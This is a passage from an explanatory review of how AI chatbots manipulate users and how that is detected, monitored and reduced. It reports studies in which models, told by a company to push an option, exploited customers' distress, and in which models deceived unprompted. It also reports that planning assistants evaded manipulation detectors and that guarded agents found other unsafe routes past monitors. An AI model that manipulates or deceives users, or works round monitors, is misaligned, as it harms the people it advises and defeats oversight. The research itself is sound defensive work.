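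### Dialogues written to order

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to write conversations between a chatbot and a user, with one model writing both sides of each conversation. Each prompt gave the model a scenario, several possible outcomes and the one the chatbot should push. In one scenario, an airport assistant tries to sell a family a fast pass through security. Others concern career decisions, historical referendums and controversial opinions.

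Most prompts also named one of seven tactics: guilt-tripping, peer pressure, emotional blackmail, fear, gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement), negging (making them feel bad about themselves) and reciprocity pressure (doing a small favour before asking for something). The remaining prompts told the chatbot only to be persuasive or only to be helpful. Seven people then rated the conversations for each tactic and for manipulation in general.

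The raters found manipulation in 84 per cent of the conversations with a named tactic, 75 per cent of the persuasive ones and 10 per cent of the helpful ones. The 75 per cent figure is the most worrying, since a company could easily tell its chatbot to be persuasive without intending anything worse. But it may be too high, because a conversation counted as showing a tactic if its average rating was at least 4 on a seven-point scale, which is the neutral midpoint if the scale starts at 1. Gaslighting was the most common tactic in the persuasive conversations, at 56 per cent, but it was among the tactics raters agreed on least.

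Contro and colleagues tested large models as judges and trained several small ones. The table gives F1 scores for the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for a small classifier built on the language model BERT.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Peer pressure | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gaslighting | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Fear | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.61 | 0.67 |
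| Negging | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The scores for general manipulation look good partly because about two thirds of the conversations were manipulative, by the paper's counts. A program that called every conversation manipulative would have an F1 of about 0.80, and the small classifier barely improves on that. The classifier also tended to give a conversation either no labels or all of them, so its scores for individual tactics are weak evidence that it can tell one tactic from another. Contro and colleagues conclude that neither detector is ready for real oversight.

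*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* comes closer to the retailer's case. For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers asked a model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, and kept the decision only if the model had a clear preference. They then wrote a private instruction from a company telling the model to get the customer to choose the *other* option. In one example, an airline customer who says money is very tight must choose between a 420-dollar refund and a 150-dollar voucher. The model recommended the refund every time without the instruction, but once instructed, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

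Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. Twelve models exploited the customer's distress or money problems. The researchers measured this by comparing each message with a version that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now."

Classifiers trained on these replies recognized such exploitation with 79 per cent accuracy from the reply alone, while LLM judges without training averaged at most 62 per cent. The test replies were probably easier than average, because the researchers used only those on which two labelling models agreed. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data. Telling whether a push came from the company was harder still. When the instruction also told the model to hide its goal, a classifier trained only on open instructions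 did little better than guessing, though training on several styles of instruction helped a lot.

None of this would catch the missing filter, because a reply counts as exploitative only if some sentence in it uses the customer's situation against her, and the retailer's assistant never wrote such a sentence.

### Asking a judge what each speaker wants

An LLM judge might do better if it first worked out each speaker's aims. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarize each speaker's intent, then gave it the conversation and both summaries and asked whether manipulation was present. The conversations came from film scripts, and the published rates imply that about 605 were manipulative and 271 were not.

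| Method | Manipulative dialogues missed | Innocent dialogues flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 187 | 96 | 68% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 159 | 101 | 70% |
| Summarizing intent first | 130 | 110 | 73% |

The summaries cut misses by 30 per cent but produced 14 more false alarms. Calling every dialogue manipulative would have been right 69 per cent of the time, and the best method still flagged about 41 per cent of the dialogues that weren't manipulative. Ma and colleagues also report that 82 per cent of the intent summaries were accurate. But they checked only whether a summary pointed to the right manipulator, in 50 dialogues that all contained one, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-4 had identified what the manipulator wanted.

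Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tried the same method on AI assistants. Language models played users facing eight kinds of decision, from what to have for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. A fifth of the assistants had instructions to lead the user to a decision that contradicted the user's goals.

On these conversations the judge erred in the opposite direction, flagging only 15 of 6,520 innocent assistants but missing 73 per cent of the malicious ones. Pi and colleagues also tried asking for a manipulation score from 0 to 10 instead. At the best threshold, 2, the misses fell to 20 per cent and the false alarms rose to 129. Nearly half of those false alarms came from the conversations about reporting wrongdoing, where an honest adviser also has to mention unpleasant risks.

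The same prompting method wrongly flagged 41 per cent of non-manipulative film dialogues and 0.2 per cent of non-manipulative assistants. The models and exact prompts also differed, but an error rate measured on one kind of conversation is a poor guide to the error rate on another.

Pi and colleagues also let some malicious assistants plan their strategy in advance. Simulated users accepted the planners' advice in 15 per cent of cases after one recommendation, compared with 2 per cent for assistants that did not plan. After a second recommendation, the figures were 36 and 6 per cent. Yet the planners received lower manipulation scores. If real people respond the same way, such a detector will be least sensitive to the most influential assistants.

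### Comparing the reply with what the model knew

*Information manipulation theory*, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack published in 1992, describes how people mislead one another while saying mostly true things. A speaker can do so in four ways, which correspond to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation:

- **Quantity:** leaving out or burying something important.
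- **Quality:** inventing or distorting facts.
- **Relation:** moving to another subject to avoid the relevant one.
- **Manner:** using vague, hedged or technical language that obscures the meaning.

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) turns the theory into a procedure. One language model splits the information the assistant had into single facts and gives each a weight: 3 if the reply's main claim depends on it, 2 if it affects how the reader interprets that claim and 1 if it is background. Another model compares each fact with the reply and scores each of the four kinds of violation as 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The procedure averages the four scores for each fact, then takes the weighted average over all the facts.

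For the washing-machine reply, the scores might look like this:

| Fact in the product notes | Weight | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked filter is the usual cause | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The owner can clean it in ten minutes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A technician costs about 180 euros | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines of this make last nine years | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
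| Current models use a third less water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is (3 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 11, or about 0.14. An honest reply that explained the filter and skipped only the water saving would score 0.02, so DECOR ranks the two replies correctly. Unlike the logical checks, it also identifies the missing facts without anyone having thought of the filter in advance.

But 0.14 is low on a scale that goes up to 1. A reply that only leaves things out cannot score above 0.25, and its score drops further with every harmless fact from the notes that it states correctly. An investigator would have to set the alarm threshold separately for each shop. Taking the highest of the four scores instead of their average would raise the result to 0.55, but Cai and colleagues found that averaging worked better with all 15 models they tried, because deceptive replies tend to combine several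 mild violations.

The test of DECOR used 600 replies to prompts that pressured a model to mislead, for instance by having it play a college recruiter with poor placement rates. Two experts labelled each reply. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5.

DECOR scored 0.935 with GPT-4o, while directly asking GPT-4o whether the reply was deceptive scored 0.899. The best rival method scored 0.931, so DECOR's advantage is mainly that it also lists the distorted facts. The choice of model made a bigger difference, with scores ranging from 0.875 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.974 for Claude Opus 4.6. When Cai and colleagues stopped splitting the information into facts, the score dropped to 0.891, slightly below the score for asking GPT-4o directly.

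DECOR did much worse on multi-turn conversations, with an AUROC of 0.654. That was still the best result, and two of the simpler judges fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate honest conversations as more deceptive than deceptive ones. These figures are rough because the test had only 47 conversations. In this test, DECOR also took its facts from the users' messages and the model's replies, so they would not have included a fact that the model knew but never mentioned.

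### Predicting whether someone will change their mind

The detectors described so far are meant to match a label. In the PUPPET experiment, people rated a belief before and after talking to GPT-4o, so a detector can instead be tested on whether it predicts how the person's belief changed.

Shen and colleagues tested nine existing measures of manipulation and persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs shifted (between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14.

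They then gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual rating shifts ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores noticeably improved only DeepSeek's predictions.

These correlations overstate how accurate the predictions are. Individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average shift for everyone would give a root-mean-square error of about 22. GPT-4o's error was 20 and Llama 3.1 70B's was 21.9. Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating, since a person who starts at 95 can hardly move up. GPT-4o could help sort many conversations by likely influence, but it could not establish that a particular person had changed their mind.

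### When manipulation is rare

Most test sets contain roughly as many manipulative conversations as innocent ones, or more, but real traffic probably contains fewer. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It catches 90 of the 100 manipulative conversations and flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are right.

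In general, if a share *π* of conversations is manipulative, and the detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, then the share of correct alarms, called *precision*, is

*cπ* ÷ (*cπ* + *w*(1 − *π*))

For half of the alarms in this example to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.9 per cent of innocent conversations. Catching the last 10 per cent of manipulative conversations instead would raise precision only from 15 to 17 per cent.

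Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, examined this problem for what they call hidden intentions, meaning covert agendas in a model's replies. They define ten categories:

- strategic vagueness
- unjustified authority
- excessive caution that suppresses legitimate questions
- invented consensus
- unsafe code
- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
- reinforcing what the user already believes
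- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

Some of these patterns fit poorly with the idea that manipulation is deliberate. A model that writes insecure code may just be bad at programming, and Srivastav and colleagues accept that such patterns can arise by accident.

The researchers built 4,000 test cases in which two small models showed a given behaviour only when a particular topic came up, so they knew which replies should contain it. They made the behaviour obvious and confined it to single replies to make it as easy as possible to detect. Trained classifiers failed when the same behaviour appeared with a new topic, with F1 scores below 0.15 in several categories. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that shared words or style with manipulative ones.

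LLM judges did better, especially when told which category to look for. Given the category, GPT-5.4 missed 18 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of innocent replies. Without it, the model missed 27 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent. Giving it all ten definitions at once reduced misses to 18 per cent but raised false alarms to 21 per cent. Claude Opus 4, when not given a category, missed almost no cases but wrongly flagged two thirds of innocent replies.

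The next table applies the precision formula to these and earlier results, assuming that 1 per cent of conversations are manipulative. The rates for Gemini are estimates from its published precision and recall (the share of manipulative conversations it caught).

| Detector and material | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct alarms at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Contro and colleagues' dialogues | 96% | about 30% | 3% |
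| Intent summaries, film dialogues | 79% | 41% | 2% |
| Intent summaries, AI assistants, yes or no | 27% | 0.2% | 54% |
| Intent summaries, AI assistants, score from 0 to 10 | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, category known | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, category unknown | 73% | 10% | 7% |
| o3, category unknown | 48% | 3% | 14% |

The judge with the most reliable alarms also missed nearly three quarters of the malicious assistants. Nobody knows what share of conversations are manipulative, and it surely varies. For a shop that has told its assistant to favour sales, the share might be 20 per cent. At that rate, even GPT-5.4 without a category would be right in about 65 per cent of its alarms.

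A detector that is too unreliable to justify an accusation based on a single conversation can still be used to compare assistants. With a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it would flag about 6 per cent of conversations from an assistant that manipulates in 1 per cent of them, and 22 per cent from one that manipulates in 20 per cent. A regulator with a few hundred transcripts from each could easily tell them apart, provided that the false-alarm rate is the same for both. It may differ if the assistants do different jobs, such as selling washing machines and giving advice about reporting crimes.

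### Strengths and weaknesses of the two families

A logical check gives the better explanation. It can list the exact statements that contradict one another or the rule that the assistant broke, and anyone can check the derivation. A trained classifier returns only a number. An LLM judge can give reasons, but they may be rationalizations. When Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, they found that it often explained manipulative replies away as harmless. DECOR falls in between, because a reader can compare its list of distorted facts with the product notes, but a language model still chose the scores.

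The logic in a logical check takes almost no computing time. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks which claims in a conversation still stand after others have been withdrawn. A language model translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as retracting a claim, and a symbolic engine applies them. After 2,000 turns, the engine can still work out the effects of a retraction in less than a microsecond. The program looks for replies that rest on withdrawn claims, not for manipulation, but it shows that most of the computing goes into the translation, which needs a language model just as a judge does. A manipulation check also needs someone to write the rules. Classifiers take little computing to run but need thousands of labelled examples, while a judge needs little more than a question.

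Text detectors have wider *coverage* than logical checks. A judge can look for any kind of manipulation on any subject, though it does this less well when it is not given a category. A logical check finds only violations of the properties somebody wrote down. For omissions, however, access to the product notes matters more than which of the two methods is used.

Logical checks should also be more robust to rewording, because two sentences translated into the same formula get the same verdict. They lose this advantage whenever the translator gives two paraphrases different formulas. Text detectors can change their verdict when only the wording changes. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected? (2025)* examines a language model's errors on deceptive texts written by people and finds that the model tends to mistake a sincere tone and a plausible story for truth, both of which a manipulator can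 supply.

The error rates cannot be compared yet, because the Umeå group has not published any for manipulation. Some of the logical check's errors would be systematic, because the 2025 definition classifies a teacher's honest proof as manipulation. It would flag similar explanations every time, no matter how accurate the translation is. In a tutoring app, where nearly every conversation is an honest explanation, these false alarms would far outnumber any correct ones.

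The two families might work better together. Suppose a second detector, with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate, checked the 585 flagged conversations and made mistakes independently of the first. About 106 conversations would remain flagged, about 81 of them (77 per cent) correctly. Two language models that read the same words probably share many mistakes. A logical check might share fewer, although it would still share some if a similar model translated the conversations into logic.

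### The comparison that nobody has run

No published study appears to have run a formal check for manipulation and a text detector on the same conversations with AI assistants. The nearest study is about the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages and then move simultaneously, so they often promise moves they don't intend to make. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated players' proposals into a logical form and used a game-playing program to estimate how attractive the offer looks to the recipient, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke the promise, and how much the sender would gain. A small classifier combined these estimates with the text of the message.

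According to the players, 95% of the messages this system flagged were lies. A small Llama model that read the message and a description of the board flagged nearly half of all messages, although only 842 of the 17,289 in the full collection were lies. Knowing what each side stood to gain evidently helped. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a program that can value every position, and nobody has such a program for conversations about products such as washing machines. The system also combines logical checks with text analysis, so its success doesn't show what a logical check can do alone.

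A proper comparison could start from the method in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, which runs the same assistant with and without a hidden goal. The researchers would know in which conversations the assistant had been given a manipulative instruction, and human readers could judge whether it had acted on it. The non-manipulative conversations should include the cases each approach is most likely to wrongly flag, such as honest explanations in several steps, corrected mistakes and facts left out because they were irrelevant.

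Both methods would then receive the same evidence, first the transcript alone and then the transcript with the product notes. The logical check would have to start from the raw text, with its rules fixed in advance, and any conversation it failed to translate would count as an error. Running it again on translations made by experts who don't know the labels would show how many errors come from the translation and how many from the definition of manipulation. An LLM judge should receive the same definition in plain English. If the judge did as well as the solver, the logic would add an explanation but no accuracy.

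The test would also need paraphrased versions of each conversation and far more innocent examples than most existing collections contain. A method that raised no false alarms in 300 innocent conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If 1 per cent of real conversations are manipulative, half of the method's alarms could then be wrong.

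## Preventing manipulation in a deployed assistant

A detector helps the woman with the broken washing machine only if somebody acts on its alarm before she orders. Nieves and colleagues claim that formal verification can "mitigate" manipulation, but mitigation can take quite different forms. The shop could check each reply before sending it and hold back the manipulative ones. A developer could train the model to mislead people less often. Or the website could leave the assistant unchanged and help the customer notice when it is manipulating her.

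### Checking replies before they go out

A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches another system as it runs and compares its behaviour with formal rules. *RV4Chatbot* (2024) applied this idea to chatbots, and its authors knew of no earlier work on human-chatbot conversations except their own. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe a monitor for language models called TRAC, which works in four steps:

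1. A *labeler*, which can itself be a language model, reads the conversation so far and reports which statements from a fixed list are now true.
2. The monitor updates a rule written in *linear temporal logic*, a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".
3. It reports that the rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided.
4. An extended version also predicts violations, and can change the model's input or replace its reply.

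In this logic, the rule that the retailer's assistant must not promote a purchase (*buy*) before it has named the cheapest known repair (*repair*) becomes:

(¬*buy* U *repair*) ∨ □¬*buy*

Here U means "until", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". The second half allows conversations in which the assistant never promotes anything. After each reply, the monitor replaces the rule with what the rest of the conversation must still satisfy.

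| Labels for the new reply | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The whole rule | Undecided |
| *repair* | True | Satisfied |
| *buy* | False | Violated |
| *buy* and *repair* | True | Satisfied |

The last row is a loophole, because a reply could spend a paragraph on the discount, mention the filter in its final line, and still pass. Alamdari and colleagues allow the monitor to treat each sentence as a separate step, which closes the loophole.

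In the washing-machine conversation, the labeler might not count the first answer as promoting a purchase, since it only lists facts. The reminder that the discount ends on Sunday promotes a purchase more clearly. The system could then generate new replies until one passes, add the remaining rule to the prompt, or let a different model answer. An assistant with a sales instruction may keep producing similar replies, so the shop would probably do better to pass the question to a model without that instruction.

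To prevent an omission, the rule has to forbid some later step until the assistant has supplied the missing fact. If it only required the assistant to mention the repair eventually, the monitor could never report a violation while the conversation was open, because the next reply might still mention it. The customer would order her machine while the verdict was still "undecided". A similar rule could forbid questions about loneliness until the assistant has explained why it is asking. That rule would apply equally to the caring assistant and the romance fraudster, so nobody would have to judge their intentions, although either could still give a false explanation.

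Alamdari and colleagues proved that TRAC's final verdicts are always correct if the labeler never makes a mistake. They tested it on truck deliveries, cooking in a text game and simulated science experiments. Even with a small model as the labeler, TRAC matched or beat leading models that read the whole log and looked for violations themselves. Those models did worse when the relevant events were further apart or there were more rules to check. The version of TRAC that intervenes significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance. But labeling the delivery of a package is much easier than deciding whether a paragraph about water consumption promotes a purchase.

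TemporalGuard comes closer to ordinary conversation. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), it turns messages into simple true-or-false statements and checks them against rules about what has happened so far. The survey describes runtime monitoring as the most immediately deployable of the methods it covers. It also notes that basic temporal logic cannot express a limit on a rate over a period, such as the rate of false alarms. A rule against pressure that builds up over twenty replies would likewise need a formal language that supports counting.

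### What enforcement achieves and costs

The clearest measurements come from agents that use *tools*, meaning software functions the model can call to look up an order or issue a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. One of its rules allows the agent to open an order only after confirming that the customer owns it. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

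Kamath and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service, with a language model playing the customer. The table gives percentages for the retail tasks. The last column covers 17 extra cases in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order.

| Agent | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Did what a hostile customer wanted |
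|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 38 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100 | 53 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93 | 77 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 92 | 71 | 4 |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100 | 74 | 0 |

The perfect scores follow from the design, because Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy the rules. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, though tasks finished by breaking the policy count as failures, which lowers the scores of the unguarded agents. Qwen3-32B took 44 per cent longer with Agent-C across the ordinary retail and airline tasks, averaging 480 seconds per task instead of 333.

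Agent-C checks only tool calls, which have a fixed format, so it needs no labeler but doesn't check what the assistant tells the customer. The retailer could require the assistant to search for repairs before placing an order, but this would prove only that the assistant had retrieved the page about the filter. The assistant could still withhold the information from the customer.

*AgentSpec* (2025) uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action, and adds only milliseconds of delay. Somebody still has to write the rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them for robot-like agents, 96 per cent of the cases the rules flagged were risky, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the risky cases.

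*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such methods and reports a less encouraging result. In one study, a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the *verifier tax*. That study used the same family of customer-service tests as Agent-C, so how much enforcement impairs task completion seems to depend heavily on the method. Agent-C may do better because it helps the model find a permitted alternative.

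A sales assistant could also get around a rule against mentioning the Sunday deadline by dwelling on the age of the machine. Nobody has measured whether this happens, because the tests of TRAC, Agent-C and *AgentSpec* did not cover manipulation. Dantas and colleagues excluded chatbot safety unless the system also planned actions, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main findings.

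### Training the model to mislead less

The best evidence on training comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares what the listener believes with the truth:

*R* = (‖*φ* − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖*φ* − *b*₀‖) ÷ *n*

The list *φ* marks each relevant statement 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The listener's degrees of belief in these statements are *b*₀ before the conversation and *b*ₙ after the speaker's *n* replies. The double bars denote the sum of the differences between these beliefs and the values in *φ*.

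Suppose the only relevant fact is that a cheap repair exists. If the customer's belief in it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over two replies, her distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, and *R* is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.2. If the assistant instead names the filter and her belief rises to 0.95 over the two replies, her distance falls to 0.05, and *R* is (0.05 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or about −0.23.

In the formal model of the listener, not mentioning a fact leaves the listener's belief about it unchanged, so an answer that omits the filter would score 0. In practice, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs, and it might estimate that talk of technicians and new machines leads the listener to believe no cheap repair exists. In either case, the honest answer scores better, provided the list of facts includes the repair.

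Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four tasks. A seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist encourages healthy eating, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide a set of items. The models deceived in about 26 per cent of their turns without being instructed to. Standard training to follow instructions did not reliably help. In the house task, Llama 3.1 70B had a misalignment score of 0.67 with this training and 0.20 without it. In the nutrition task, its score was lower with the training, at 0.33 against 0.52.

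They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the house task by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a numerical reward. The most successful version was trained with the PPO algorithm and rewarded for low misalignment over a whole conversation.

| Seller in the house task | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base version | 0.52 | 0.42 |
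| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, trained on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline reduction of 77.6 per cent compares the last row with the instruction-trained model. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice. Some of the loss may result from honesty, since a seller who admits that a house has no garage will attract fewer viewers. Training on filtered dialogues halved the misalignment and barely reduced reward, so it might suit a shop better.

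"77.6 per cent less deception" may also be a poor description of the result. *R* can be negative before rescaling, but the published scores run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear across the original range, 0.5 means that the listener ended up no better or worse informed, and 0.11 means that the trained seller left buyers much better informed, which would be a good result.

Belief misalignment was both the training reward and the test measure, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy the simulated listener. Human ratings of 60 dialogues support the measure (correlation 0.79), but the results after training come from the automatic scores. The evaluation also doesn't test whether the seller stays honest when it is selling washing machines or when a retailer privately tells it to favour sales.

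### Telling the user

The earlier experiments on influence had no condition in which people learned of the assistant's goal. Three studies from 2026 include one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books higher, 22 per cent of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61 per cent chose one. Some participants were warned that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw those books labelled "Sponsored".

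Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. Another saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) went further by marking manipulation during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, adapted from the PUPPET experiment. About half saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive.

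| Study | What people were told | Influence without it | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Some books are sponsored, and which ones | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | 12.6-point shift | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 12.6-point shift | 6.3 points |
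| Smith and colleagues | Which replies use which tactic, and why | 15.3-point shift | 3.3 points |

The "AI-generated" label failed because participants already knew that they had talked to a chatbot. At least 98 per cent in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. Revealing the instructions halved the effect, which suggests that concealment accounted for a good part of it and the arguments for much of the rest. But people may also have discounted good arguments because of their source, so the remaining 6.3 points are not necessarily how much the arguments should have moved them.

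The sponsorship result is uncertain. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, but the margins of error allow anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. The warning also left out some of the chatbot's instructions, and a sponsored novel may be as good as any other, so people had little reason to avoid it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes a similar pattern in earlier research, where disclosure changed people's opinions of AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they selected or shared.

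The DISARM result depends on information that a real warning system would lack. The chatbot chose a tactic and a goal before each reply, and the interface read these directly. When Smith and colleagues tried a language model that saw only the text, its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators (kappa of at most 0.11). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). The reduction from 15.3 to 3.3 points is therefore closer to what warnings might achieve with a perfect detector.

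Smith and colleagues also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so the warnings may have taught people to spot manipulation or simply to distrust whatever the chatbot said. The difference matters because, if manipulation is rare, most alarms in deployment would be false. Even with accurate warnings, users challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages and carried on without any resistance in about 40 per cent.

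The retailer could do without a detector by stating on its website that the assistant has instructions to favour sales. This would be cheap, and the policy experiment suggests that it would help. But the customer still wouldn't know about the filter, and would have to trust the retailer to be honest in the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

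### Proving something about every conversation

None of these measures establishes what the assistant will do with the next customer. *Model checking* can establish this for a system with a limited number of states. If the retailer's assistant followed fixed rules, a model of it might record the current topic (the fault, repairs, replacements or delivery), whether the assistant has named the cheapest repair, and whether it has promoted a purchase. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states.

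The checker starts from the opening state and follows every permitted move until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state where the assistant has promoted a purchase without naming the repair, it prints the path that led there. For example, the path might show that the customer asked about delivery and the delivery rule automatically added the current discount. If the checker never reaches such a state, no conversation under these rules can break the property, however long it lasts, because every conversation moves through the same 16 states.

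Free text doesn't reduce to a small set of states. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 words, and the next reply can depend on any word in the previous ones. A language model chooses words by probability and usually gives almost any continuation at least a tiny chance. If a checker could explore every continuation, it would nearly always find a manipulative one, so it would be more useful to know how often the model produces them.

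Researchers can still check smaller parts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) mentions a 2025 system in which a language model converts an agent's plan into a finite model and NuSMV, a standard checker, examines it. A plan is complete before the agent acts, but a conversation depends on what the customer says next. Nieves and colleagues propose examining "all potential continuations of a dialogue" once each turn has become a formal move. That would work if somebody listed the possible topics and arguments in advance, but the result would apply only to that list, and the assistant could still say something outside it.

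A monitor could connect the model to the deployed assistant. The shop would first prove that its 16-state model is safe, then block any reply that doesn't match a permitted move. The guarantee would then depend on the labeler. If the labeler missed 5 per cent of purchase promotions, about 5 per cent of the forbidden ones would still reach customers.

### Estimating how often it will happen

The alternative is *statistical certification*, which tests a random sample of conversations and calculates how high the true rate of violations could plausibly be. If the assistant breaks the rule in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper limit after a clean test, set this equal to 0.05:

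*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 300, this gives 0.0099, or just under 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 conversations would contain no violations less than 5 per cent of the time. When there are no violations, the limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a limit of 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 conversations. A single violation in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

This test works for any assistant, regardless of how it works internally, but it gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof. A shop's assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day could pass and still mislead nearly 100 customers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognizes every violation. If the tester catches only 73 per cent, as GPT-5.4 did in the hidden-intentions tests when it was not told which category to look for, the upper limit on the violation rate rises to about 1.4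 per cent. At that judge's false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, about 30 conversations without violations would also need a second look.

The result applies only to the kind of users in the sample. Suppose 5 per cent of the shop's customers are particularly vulnerable, so that about 15 of the 300 conversations involve them. If none of those 15 conversations contains a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate for that group is 18 per cent. An assistant that exploits vulnerable people could therefore pass the test, and the tester would have to sample vulnerable customers separately to detect the problem.

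Simulated customers are cheaper, but a model may manipulate them more often than it does real people, as the Gemini experiments showed. The shop would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions, since the old sample came from a different assistant.

### Whether agents have "no future" without formal verification

The title of the 2026 position paper, *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, makes a much stronger claim than that such verification would be useful. The argument has roughly these steps:

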